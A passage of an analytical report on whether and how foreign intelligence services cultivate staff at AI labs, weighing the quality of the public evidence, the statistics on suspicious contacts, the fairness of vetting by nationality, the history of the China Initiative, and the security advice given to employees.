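| LinkedIn requests to Mulvenon, 2025 | Online, possibly a first step in cultivation | The Times of London | He described them under his own name | Who sent them and why |
| Nvidia affair, 2026 | Romantic relationship, alleged honey trap | US officials, via Ma | Huang admitted the affair | Whether she was a spy, which China denies and Huang does not believe |
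| Messages to Alfozan, 2025–2026 | Online, either job recruitment or cultivation | Prosecutors, via Bot Mutiny | Prosecutors quoted messages in a court filing | Whether the royal wanted anything besides his labour |
| Recorder at OpenAI, 2026 | Alleged insider act | US Department of Justice | OpenAI found a device | Whether Alfozan planted it, and for whom |
| Palantir surveillance, 2026 | In person, with alleged electronic collection | Prosecutors, via Martin | A grand jury indicted D'iu | Whether prosecutors can prove the charges |
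| False applicants at Anthropic | Attempted infiltration through hiring | Anthropic, via Constantin | The company acknowledged attempts | Who the applicants were working for |
| NSA statement, 2026 | Unspecified | Lotz | The agency made the claim publicly | Which countries, which methods and how often |

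## How reliable the public evidence is

Even if all the cases reported so far are accurate, nobody could use them to estimate how likely an ordinary AI engineer is to meet a spy. A few cases can show that intelligence services cultivate AI researchers and engineers online, but showing how common or effective this is requires other evidence. News reports tend not to separate these questions.

- Do approaches happen? One well-documented case is enough to answer this. For phishing emails the answer is yes, because OpenAI confirmed that someone had sent them to its employees. For slow online cultivation, the messages to Alfozan come closest, and they may have been an honest job offer.
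- How often do they happen? An answer requires a count of approaches and the number of people who might have received one.
- Who is behind them? This is the problem of attribution, the judgement that a given state or group was behind an act, and the grounds for it.
- How many succeed? Published counts usually stop at the first contact. Germany's domestic intelligence service reported approaches to more than 10,000 people in defence and government in 2017, according to Lisenbee, in *Covert Connections*, an article by a US Air Force officer. That total doesn't show how many of them replied, let alone how many gave anything away.
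- Do AI staff receive more approaches than comparable professionals? Somebody would have to ask AI engineers and, say, chip designers the same questions over the same period. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

The NSA's statement that foreign services are targeting people at AI labs helps answer the first question in general terms, but none of the others.

### What each kind of source can show

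| Kind of source | What it can show | What its author may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Court finding | That evidence met a legal standard after the defence had challenged it | Usually little |
| Criminal charge | What investigators believe they can prove, often with dates and messages | A conviction, publicity |
| Company disclosure | Events that only the company could see | Government help, or calmer customers and shareholders |
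| Security-firm report | Technical traces that other specialists can check | Customers |
| Official statement | Conclusions from secret intelligence | Budgets, powers, pressure on a rival state |
| Named witness | A first-hand account from someone with a reputation to lose | Attention, sometimes clients |
| Anonymous witness | Events that nobody would describe openly | A chance to influence the story at little personal risk |

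A court finding is the strongest of these kinds of evidence, but it settles only the charges that prosecutors brought. A judge threw out Linwei Ding's espionage convictions for lack of proof, which doesn't establish that no official was involved. *China's spies have long been rampant in Silicon Valley* (Dorfman and Cadell, 2026), a Washington Post article, still listed the seven espionage convictions three months later without mentioning the ruling, and IANS also left the ruling out in December. Counting articles would therefore make the espionage case against Ding look stronger than it is. The October sanctions on his company don't supply the missing proof, because a government can impose sanctions without convincing a jury.

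AI labs have reasons both to exaggerate the threat of espionage and to keep quiet about it. If foreign spies want a lab's secrets, the secrets look valuable, and the lab can ask for government protection or tighter controls on foreign rivals. But a report of a successful theft might frighten customers and investors.

Officials have interests too, and some of their warnings are also arguments for larger budgets. In August 2025, Cattler, the director of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, said that growing threats would probably mean more work for his agency (ALXnow, *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference*, 2025). In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). Both statements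 may still be true, since people who have spent their careers on espionage are the most likely to know.

Denials by accused governments are very weak evidence either way. China, for example, would deny running a source inside an American company whether or not it had one.

Some public claims are much easier to check than others, so Isackson (2026) seems too pessimistic in arguing, in *How Hollywood, Langley and The New York Times Turned an AI Bubble*, that deception in business, intelligence and the media makes it nearly impossible for ordinary readers to separate fact from fiction. Dorfman and Cadell report that in September 2026 MI5 warned that a particular research institute in Beijing was covertly funding AI and cybersecurity research to help China's Ministry of State Security spy. If MI5 is wrong, the institute's research partners could notice. By contrast, the NSA gave no examples,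 so outsiders have nothing to check.

### How a stranger becomes "most likely a spy"

Google's security team told one of the company's engineers that a woman who had approached him at a gym was most likely a spy. The public doesn't know how the team reached that view, but such a judgement usually begins when an employee notices something odd. A security team can then check whether the stranger's employer exists, whether anyone there knows her and whether her photographs belong to somebody else.

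If her story fails these checks, she is probably lying about who she is, but romance scammers, private investigators and people cheating on their partners also lie about that. The team might next search other employees' reports for the same face, phone number or story. A stranger who has approached four members of one team under three names is probably interested in their work, although she could be collecting information for a business competitor rather than an intelligence service.

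To connect someone with a state, investigators usually need evidence that a company can't get by itself, such as the person's messages to a known intelligence officer, or records of payments and instructions. The FBI may have such evidence and warn the company privately. The company could then have good reasons for its conclusion that it can't disclose.

If one friendly stranger in a thousand were a spy, Google would have needed evidence about a thousand times more likely to be seen with a spy than with an innocent person just to reach even odds that this stranger was one. A doubtful remark about a home town and a suggestion of lunch are much weaker evidence than that. Google may have known much more than the engineer told The New York Times, started from an estimate much higher than one in a thousand, or been overconfident.

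The best confirmation comes from people who did the cultivating. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty in a US court in 2020 to acting as an agent of Chinese intelligence. His fake job advertisement drew more than 400 CVs, 90% of them from US military and government personnel with security clearances, according to Lisenbee. The people he dealt with had little chance of working out that he worked for Chinese intelligence. One security specialist corresponded with him for five years and recommended him on LinkedIn in at least eight categories.

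Many suspicions are never tested in court. Dorfman and Cadell report that FBI officials believe a Chinese student who befriended Californian politicians between 2011 and 2015 was working for the Ministry of State Security. She left the United States in 2015, and no court has examined the evidence.

### The nearest thing to statistics

The closest thing to regular statistics on foreign approaches comes from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees about 13,000 facilities that handle classified work. Companies and universities send it reports of suspicious contacts, and the agency decides which ones look like real attempts to get sensitive information or technology.

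In fiscal 2025, which ended that September, reports fell from about 32,000 to 22,000 while incidents rose from just over 2,700 to about 2,900, so the share of reports that DCSA counted as incidents rose from about 8% to 13%. Perhaps contractors sent in fewer trivial reports, or analysts became more willing to count a report as an incident. The increase in incidents is also small enough for rounding to matter. If both totals are rounded to the nearest or next lowest hundred, the true increase could be between about 2% and 9%.

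DCSA officials have given different totals. Cattler said the agency considered 3,000 to 4,000 of the previous year's 32,000 reports serious. Another official, Redding, cited 30,000 suspicious contacts a year and "4,000 or 5,000 credible reports", according to Air University's *Agency protects DOD classified work from adversaries*. They may have been using different definitions, but the gap between 2,700 and 5,000 is more than ten times the yearly increase.

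Comparisons over longer periods are even less reliable. DCSA's *Targeting U.S. Technologies* recorded 6,026 suspicious contact reports for fiscal 2018, and Lisenbee gives a figure of over 26,000 for fiscal 2022. The 2018 total included only contacts that the agency thought at least as likely as not to be attempts to get unauthorised access or compromise an employee, whereas the later one seems to include everything that contractors sent in. The apparent fourfold rise is therefore no better evidence of a trend than the apparent halving between the 6,026 reports of 2018 and the 2,900 incidents of 2025.

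#### What the incidents involved

DCSA (2026) used fiscal 2024 data to break down reported attempts by method. The most common, at 28%, was sending a résumé to a company with security clearance. Another 21% involved the "exploitation of experts" through paid consultations and similar requests, and 16% involved business dealings such as partnerships. Email was the most common route, used in 32% of incidents.

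The figure for experts is the most relevant to cultivation. If the percentages apply to the 2,700 or so incidents, about 570 involved experts, so paid advice is probably a common route into the defence industry. The figure for résumés is harder to interpret, because someone who applies to a defence company may just want a job. DCSA did not explain in its announcement how it distinguishes genuine applicants from those seeking information. It also attributed 43% of incidents to entities from East Asia and the Pacific, but that figure doesn't show how many of those entities were working for a government.

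None of this gives a rate for AI staff. The most sought-after technologies were aeronautic systems, software and other advanced services, and AI could fall under software or be spread across several categories. A frontier lab with a classified contract might be among the 13,000 facilities, but many of its researchers would not work on that contract and might never report anything to DCSA.

#### How many are false alarms

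Lisenbee begins his article with a LinkedIn message that he considers suspicious. The sender offers $200 to $300 an hour for a phone call, lasting about an hour, with a client who is "researching security solutions". An honest expert network would send an almost identical message, and Lisenbee gives no evidence that this sender was hostile. If many people in the defence industry report such messages, the number of reports will partly depend on how busy the expert networks are.

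DCSA discards about 90% of the reports, which should remove most of the false alarms, but outsiders can't tell how accurately it sorts them. Suppose 1,500 of the 32,000 reports in fiscal 2024 described real attempts. If analysts recognised 80% of those and wrongly counted 5% of the other 30,500, they would record 1,200 real incidents and 1,525 false ones. The total of 2,725 would match the published figure, but more than half of the recorded incidents would be false. The total would be almost the same if there had been 3,000 real attempts and analysts had recognised 85% of them and wrongly counted 0.6% of the other reports, but then about 94% of the recorded incidents would be real.

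DCSA may also have trouble seeing patterns in its own records. In April 2026, the Government Accountability Office found that DCSA's computer system lacked analytic capabilities that would make risks and regional trends easier to identify, according to HSToday's *GAO*. The audit dealt mainly with how DCSA supervises contractors, so the problem may not extend to its threat figures.

Redding said that the FBI opens an espionage case every 12 hours on average. In 2022 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, had given the same rate, two a day, for new investigations into Chinese attempts to steal American technology. Redding may have had newer figures, or he may have been repeating Wray's number as a figure for espionage cases in general. Both figures count investigations, some of which find nothing.

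### Why more reports may mean more training

Suspected honey traps at Google nearly doubled, by one estimate, in a year when labs were teaching their staff to look for them. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) reported that leading companies, including OpenAI, were introducing strict counterintelligence training that covered honey traps.

Training alone can double the number of reports. Suppose a lab's staff have 20 hostile encounters and 10,000 innocent ones in a year. Before the training, they report 30% of the hostile encounters and 0.1% of the innocent ones, for a total of 16 reports. If the training doubles both rates, they make 32 reports the next year, although the number of hostile encounters hasn't changed. Most of the reports are false alarms in both years.

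If a lab receives more reports of hostile approaches after training its employees, it could test whether the training caused the increase. If it did, many of the new reports should describe events from before the course, such as an odd dinner or message that employees now remember. If hostile approaches had become more common, reports should also have risen at similar companies that gave no training. The labs have some of the records needed for this comparison but don't appear to have published them.

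DCSA will face the same difficulty with its next figures. In January 2026 it began a campaign urging defence contractors' staff to report suspicious contacts. The campaign came too late to affect the fiscal 2025 totals, but it could be one reason for any rise in reports in fiscal 2026.

### What the silence means

No public case seems to show a fake consultancy recruiting a frontier lab employee step by step. Such attempts may be very rare, or they may be common and the employees, labs and governments that discovered them have kept quiet.

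Companies and governments have kept some cases quiet. Dorfman and Cadell describe a previously unreported one from the late 1980s. FBI agents identified a suspected Chinese operative at a Silicon Valley firm that did classified research, tapped his phone and caught him trying to fly to Beijing with a smuggled computer disk. The firm refused to help with a prosecution because it "didn't want the bad press", according to LaRae Quy, a former FBI agent who worked on the case, and federal officials let the matter drop. The story depends heavily on Quy's memory, but she spoke on the record, and her account reflects badly on the government as well as the firm.

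In a more recent case, President Trump kept information about the Nvidia affair to himself for a year because he feared damaging the company, according to New York Times reporting cited by Dorfman and Cadell. Governments can also keep information secret for more ordinary reasons, such as security. Lisenbee declined on those grounds to say how many suspicious LinkedIn offers federal investigators were looking into.

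These examples show that a case can stay secret for decades, but not how many cases are secret now. How much can be inferred from the absence of public cases depends on the chance that any one approach becomes public. If that chance is 1%, ten approaches would produce no public case 90% of the time, 100 approaches 37% of the time, and 500 approaches less than 1% of the time. The absence of public cases would then be strong evidence against 500 approaches but only weak evidence against 100. If the chance is 0.1%, even 500 approaches would produce no public case 61% of the time.

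This calculation treats each approach as separate, but one arrest can expose dozens at once, so records seized from people like Yeo would be especially informative. If services seldom pursue AI staff, few AI staff should be named in those records. Anonymous surveys of lab employees should also find few credible approaches, even among people who have left and no longer worry about their careers. If approaches are common but hidden, the surveys should find many more than the press has reported, and old cases should keep becoming public.

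Treating the lack of public cases as evidence of the spies' skill makes the claim that they target AI researchers impossible to test, because many public cases would support it too.

The FBI may already have some of the evidence. When it seized the domains of 13 fake consulting firms in June 2026, officials described the targets as current and former security clearance holders, which suggests that AI staff were not the firms' main targets. Some AI staff may still have replied without officials mentioning them, since investigators looking for leaks of classified information might have paid little attention to an engineer who had only company secrets to give away.

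## Foreign ties and the danger of wrong suspicion

Nobody outside the labs and intelligence agencies knows which AI employees, if any, foreign services have recruited. Employees' countries of origin are much easier to see, and some people in the industry treat foreign origin as a warning sign. After the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room, Palmer Luckey of the weapons maker Anduril and Shaun Maguire of Sequoia argued that the industry should focus on hiring US citizens, according to Washington Post reporting quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). OpenAI employees discussed whether the Trump administration might press the company not to hire foreign nationals.

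Participants in this debate tend to confuse the claim that a state can pressure people through their relatives or citizenship with the claim that nationality identifies likely spies.

There is good evidence that states pressure people. A government can threaten relatives or refuse to renew a passport. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. But a US citizen with parents in Shanghai may be easier to threaten than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in California, so nationality is a crude guide even to who is vulnerable to pressure.

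Foreign citizenship is a poor guide to who is a spy. Even if every foreign agent at a lab were a Chinese citizen, nearly all the Chinese citizens there would be innocent, as long as agents are rare. Some of the most damaging spies against the United States, such as Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, were US citizens with security clearances.

### How many researchers come from abroad

*Voices of Innovation*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that about 70% of the leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, and that China was one of the most common places of origin. But most of the people it counted were late in their careers or retired, and about 74% had held university posts, so the figure may not describe the staff of a frontier lab well.

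Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, studied a sample of 675 researchers who had papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. Of those working at US institutions, 31% had taken their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in Europe and India. By 2022 the Chinese share may have reached 38%, according to Index.vn's *China's AI edge aided by a large STEM workforce*. Studies of this kind infer origin from the country of a person's first degree, so they count someone who grew up in Nanjing and took a first degree at Berkeley as American.

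The labs don't publish such figures for their own staff. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, all 11 researchers it named were immigrants, and seven were born in China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*). A rule that treated Chinese origin as suspicious would therefore cover a large share of the people who build American AI.

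### Arguments for and against closer vetting

The argument for paying attention to foreign ties is that a lab can't protect staff from pressure it doesn't know about, and that one person with access to model weights could do enormous damage. Maguire wrote that Silicon Valley had shown "maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote in court papers in March 2026 that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the concerns behind the Defense Department's dispute with the company. The government had to submit its reasons for labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called that record "slim". The remark covered the whole record, so it doesn't settle whether Michael's concern was reasonable.

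Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* makes a more careful case for vetting, proposing that labs examine a person's contacts and access instead of relying on nationality. For most employees, labs would check only immigration status and government watch lists. They would look more closely at the foreign contacts of people who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous knowledge of weapons, and most closely at the few who could move model weights.

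American export law already depends partly on nationality. Showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Defence and semiconductor companies have worked under this rule for decades, using written plans that set out who may see which technology.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a much blunter rule on Anthropic, requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own staff, could use the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and four days later it lifted the controls. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI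 models Fable 5 and Mythos* pointed out that so many foreigners work on these models that applying such a rule generally might make it illegal for the labs to develop them.

Such a rule would not even have covered Alfozan. He had a green card, according to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), and export law treats permanent residents as US persons. Someone reviewing his contacts would at least have had something to ask about, since he said on a podcast that he belonged to a group of Saudi professionals who advised organisations in the kingdom. The reviewer might also have found nothing wrong, because advising a social insurance agency back home is not suspicious in itself.

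Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" in April and wanted a faster route to citizenship for them. *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, adds that every Chinese-born researcher who works in the United States is one fewer for China. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who have spent years studying how China acquires foreign technology, also warn in CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026) that "overreaction can weaken the ecosystem that the policies are meant to defend".

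Suspicion could also make cultivation harder to detect. If a Chinese-born engineer gets an odd message from a supposed recruiter, a security team wants to hear about it. But if she expects the team to investigate her, she may delete the message and say nothing.

### What a very good test would do

Suppose a company has 10,000 staff, five of whom are foreign agents. It has a test that catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else, which is probably much more accurate than any real method. On average, the test would flag 4.5 agents and about 100 of the other 9,995 people, so someone it flags would have only a 4.3% chance of being an agent.

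Now suppose that 3,000 of the staff are foreign nationals and that four of the five agents are among them.

| | Foreign nationals | US citizens | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Agents | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Agents flagged, on average | 3.6 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Innocent people flagged | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Chance that a flagged person is an agent | 10.7% | 1.3% | 4.3% |

If the company tested only foreign nationals, it would wrongly flag 30 people instead of 100 and still find most of the agents. This is the best statistical argument for using nationality, but it depends on the assumption that four of the five agents are foreign. If agents were spread evenly across the staff, a flagged foreigner would be no more likely to be an agent than a flagged American. An intelligence service that learned of the policy could also target the other 7,000 people. A company that looked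 only for Chinese ties would miss anyone working for Russia, a Persian Gulf state or a corporate competitor, all of which IANS lists among the threats to AI companies.

Nationality without the test is almost useless. The company would have to suspect 3,000 people to include four agents, or one in 750.

The assumed rate of five agents in 10,000 may also be far too high. At Taylor and Snow's upper limit of one spy in 100,000, the company would have a tenth of an agent on average, and the test would flag about 1,100 innocent people for every agent it found.

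How much this matters depends on what happens to the people it flags. A private conversation about travel plans does little harm to an innocent employee, but losing access to the models she works on could end her career at the lab.

A second, independent check of the same accuracy would leave about four agents and one innocent person, but checks of foreign ties tend to be wrong about the same people. The arms-export rules that Just Security takes as a model screen for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their nationals, and business or financial ties there. A researcher who phones her mother in Wuhan every week, visits each spring and owns a share of the family flat could have all three. Vetting people by their contacts is fairer than vetting them by passport, but it may pick out many of the same people unless someone asks what the contacts are about.

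### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage. Some of the cases the department included in the initiative were strong, such as the prosecution of Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security whom a jury convicted in 2021 of plotting to steal aircraft engine technology.

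Prosecutors did much worse in the cases against academics. Law360's *'Overheated'* reports that they indicted nearly two dozen, overwhelmingly over errors on government paperwork or alleged false statements to investigators, and that more of the cases were dismissed than ended in conviction.

In July 2021 the Justice Department dropped charges against five Chinese researchers accused of hiding military ties on their visa applications. One was the visiting researcher at Stanford whose case the Stanford Review later called espionage. Another was a doctoral candidate in AI, according to Axios' *DOJ drops cases against 5 Chinese researchers* (2021). A draft FBI analysis had questioned a main premise of the investigations, according to VOA's *US Dismisses Visa Fraud Charges Against Chinese Scientists*. That September a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee accused of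 hiding a post in China to get NASA funding. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told the Los Angeles Times that the FBI and the department were "under pressure to produce indictments" (*Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling*, 2021).

Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, spent nearly a year on leave while facing charges that he had concealed Chinese affiliations. In January 2022 an Energy Department official told prosecutors that Chen had never been required to disclose them, and two weeks later they dropped the case, according to CBS News' *Justice Department drops China spy initiative as past target speaks out*. The same week, prosecutors agreed to drop 58 of 59 counts against Simon Ang, formerly of the University of Arkansas, according to Arnold & Porter's *Uncertain Future for China Initiative After It Closes Two Cases* (2022). Ang pleaded guilty to one count of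 lying to the FBI. In September 2022 a judge reversed three of the four convictions of Franklin Tao, a chemical engineer in Kansas, according to Robitzski, in *Department of Justice Ends Controversial China Initiative*.

A dropped charge doesn't prove that someone did nothing wrong, and Ang admitted to a crime. But the department set out to catch spies and, at universities, mostly found disputes over forms. Chen's case suggests how that can happen, because prosecutors seem to have treated an undisclosed Chinese affiliation as a sign of concealment before establishing whether he had to disclose it.

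Attorney General Merrick Garland denied that the Justice Department ever investigated people because of their ethnicity or country of origin. Gorski and Toomey (2021) believe there was bias, and cite Andrew Kim's study of the ethnicity and sentences of people charged under the Economic Espionage Act. A high share of Asian defendants does not prove bias, because China might be behind more of the thefts. Comparing how often cases against each group fail would be a better test, since prosecutors who need less evidence to charge one group should lose more of those cases.

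The U.S. Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022 but kept bringing cases related to China. Its officials indicated they would be more careful and focus on cases with a demonstrable link to the Chinese government, according to Reuters Legal News (2022).

### Who left, and who stopped coming

In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Other surveys reported by AIP suggested widespread anxiety among researchers. Studies also found that the number of Chinese-origin scientists leaving the United States rose sharply across many disciplines.

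AI researchers seem to have been an exception. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 people in the 2019 NeurIPS sample who had earned their first degree in China and worked at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten worked in China and three were elsewhere. In the past, about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the US for a doctorate stayed long term. If that rate still held, 87 or fewer out of 100 would stay about one time in five, so these figures don't show that more people are leaving.

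They cover only people who had already arrived. Sheehan and Zhuang found signs, in limited data, that more of China's best young researchers now stay at home. Visa delays, the pandemic and better jobs in China could all have contributed, and nobody can say how much of the change was due to the Initiative. Even a few departures can matter. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who went to China, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. Sheehan and Zhuang don't suggest that suspicion drove him out.

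### What US employment law allows

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with 15 or more staff from refusing to hire people, firing them or treating them worse at work because of their national origin. It makes an exception when a person lacks a security clearance that federal law or an executive order requires for the job, but most jobs at AI labs don't require a clearance.

US immigration law generally bars employers from favoring citizens over refugees and many green-card holders unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. People on temporary visas don't have this protection, but Title VII still covers them. A weapons company may therefore be allowed to hire only citizens for some jobs. A lab that followed Luckey and Maguire's advice for every job would probably break the law. Asking everyone with access to model weights the same questions about foreign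 contacts would be legally safer.

In California, an employer who hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must tell the person what the inquiry covers, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". Just Security suggests that the federal government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation.

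That would protect the government's sources, but the employee couldn't correct a mistake she never saw. The case against Chen failed because somebody checked the accusation against the disclosure rules. A lab that was only advised to keep an engineer away from its models might never find out that the advice rested on a similar error.

### China's limits on its own AI staff

Chinese officials have similar worries about their own researchers. In March 2025 they reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States, partly for fear of leaks and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Bloomberg reported that by May 2026 some people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) noted that it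 was unclear which ranks or roles this covered. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that some companies were asking top researchers to hand over their passports.

Since 15 September 2026, China has been able to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export or import rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Someone who commits a crime abroad that endangers national security can face an exit ban of six months to three years after returning, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). China's internet regulator said the measures were aimed at illegal activity, not ordinary travellers.

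Later that month, *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives now needed approval even for short trips. It was not a blanket ban, and it was unclear how many families were affected. The stated worry was that knowledge would reach the United States, but a government that decides whether someone's family may travel can also use that power to pressure that person.

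China's Ministry of State Security publicly warns citizens about foreign recruiters too. In August 2023 it said that the CIA had recruited an employee of a Chinese military-industrial company who had gone to study in Italy. It said an American embassy official befriended the man over dinners, outings and trips to the opera, and later offered him money and help with moving to the United States. The ministry has an interest in making such stories vivid, and outsiders can't check this one, but it describes the same slow cultivation that Western agencies attribute to China.

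Chinese officials hold engineers' passports, which suggests that Chinese nationality is not a reliable sign of loyalty to Beijing. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* argues that Western countries should not copy these controls but try to keep researchers with better funding and carefully designed safeguards. China's restrictions may help them do so, because a Chinese researcher in California who is thinking of going home now has to consider whether she could leave again.

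## Security advice on unsolicited approaches and what is known of its effect

An unsolicited approach is a first contact that the recipient did not seek. Advice on handling one applies to everybody at a lab, regardless of nationality, which makes it fairer and much cheaper than vetting people by their foreign ties. Governments, researchers and the labs have all produced such advice, but almost no one has tested whether it changes what people do when a friendly stranger offers them money.

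### What the security agencies recommend

The Five Eyes agencies' June 2026 bulletin advised only that people who suspect an approach contact their employer's security office, and left further advice to each country. MI5 referred job seekers to a guide called *Applicant Beware*, according to WiredGov's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026). Neighbourhood Alert, a British crime-prevention service, told its members that the guide covers suspicious adverts and the behaviour of fake recruiters.

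The Government of Canada published a longer list of warning signs, including a senior job title beside a very young face, a company with no physical address, and an "expert" post that requires little experience. Some other signs on the list, such as spelling mistakes, are becoming less reliable. For example, the people behind the "VAGue Focus" accounts used ChatGPT to translate their messages into English. A reverse image search can find a stolen profile photograph but not a face that an AI model has just generated. Signs that follow from the cultivator's purpose should stay useful for longer, because he eventually has to ask for something that isn't public. The Canadian list includes a promise of higher pay for such material.

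The Canadian advice also includes demanding more information from a doubtful employer, since a company that can't supply basic details may be fake. But a fake company may be able to supply them too, and the people behind the fake consultancies whose websites the FBI seized might well have had good answers ready.

The NPSA's staff materials for Britain's *Think Before You Link* campaign list four steps: recognise the profile, realise the potential threat, report it to a security manager, and remove it from your network.

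The five agencies have also written advice for startups. In October 2023 their heads launched the "Secure Innovation" principles, which are to know the threats and to secure the business environment, products, partnerships and growth. Much of the advice concerns investors, suppliers and the company's own systems. It includes finding out who is behind an investor and putting one senior person in charge of security. Naming that person costs almost nothing and gives employees someone to tell about an odd message.

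"Trusted Research", the British guidance for universities, includes similar questions about research partners, such as who they are and what else they might do with the results. These questions are useful to a university about to sign a contract, but less useful to a doctoral student who gets a friendly, unsolicited message.

### Vetting, model weights and the US government

American officials have paid more attention to vetting. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect their AI. The partnerships may include help with personnel vetting, shared threat intelligence and joint exercises in attacking AI systems. The effort is voluntary, according to *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment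 of AI*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The deadline passed on 3 October. The NSA has since said it is working with the labs, but nobody seems to have published how many employees, if any, the government has helped to vet.

Sharing intelligence with labs could do more than vetting to stop cultivation. Vetting examines the employee, who may be honest when the first message arrives. If the FBI gave a lab the names of a dozen cover companies, the lab could search its staff's reports of unsolicited approaches for those names the same day and warn anyone who had replied.

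In April, Republican senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage. Their letter, published in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), contains questions but no advice. They asked how each company vets staff and watches for insider threats, how many people can access its model weights, how many Chinese nationals it employs, and whether it would tell the government if a foreign-linked actor had accessed or copied sensitive information. They did not ask how staff learn to recognise an approach, or whether a company would report one that failed. Failed approaches are probably the best early warning available, because the target can describe them.

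RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, describes 38 ways to steal a lab's model weights, including bribing and extorting staff, and sets out five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers. It recommends keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and running an insider-threat programme. These measures limit what a recruited employee can hand over, even if nobody notices the recruitment. They are much less useful for protecting algorithmic secrets, which employees can memorise.

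Nevo and Lahav also worked on *AI Security Priorities*, which drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere. It includes vetting adapted to sensitive AI work as a priority area, but the experts did not score it among the ten most important. None of those ten is about teaching staff to recognise approaches, though systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports came second. The ranking covers all of AI security, including attacks by AI agents, so a low place for vetting doesn't mean the experts thought it useless. Several of its authors work for companies that could profit from the recommendations. The paper discloses this conflict, and RAND asked independent reviewers to consider it.

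### What the labs tell their staff

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all issued advice this year, The New York Times reported. According to IANS, the advice ranged from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars. OpenAI's security briefings use old espionage cases, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by The Korea Daily. In one, foreign operatives sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, then tried different women, and then men. The Korea Daily also mentions privacy screens for laptops on public transport, wiping whiteboards so cleaners can't read them, and care with company-branded clothing. It misnames the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, so its smaller details deserve some caution.

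Nearly all the reported advice concerns meeting people in person. The labs may well warn staff about paid consulting and fake recruiters too, but newspapers have less reason to report those warnings.

Other measures restrict employees' access and monitor their activity. OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and most staff at Meta can't enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, according to Financial Times reporting summarised by Constantin. Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles that include monitoring its own staff. It also requires several employees to approve access to core datasets, The Korea Daily reports, while Google has used an AI system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious patterns in what employees open. Facade might detect an engineer downloading files for a client, but it would not detect her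 answering the client's questions from memory on her own phone.

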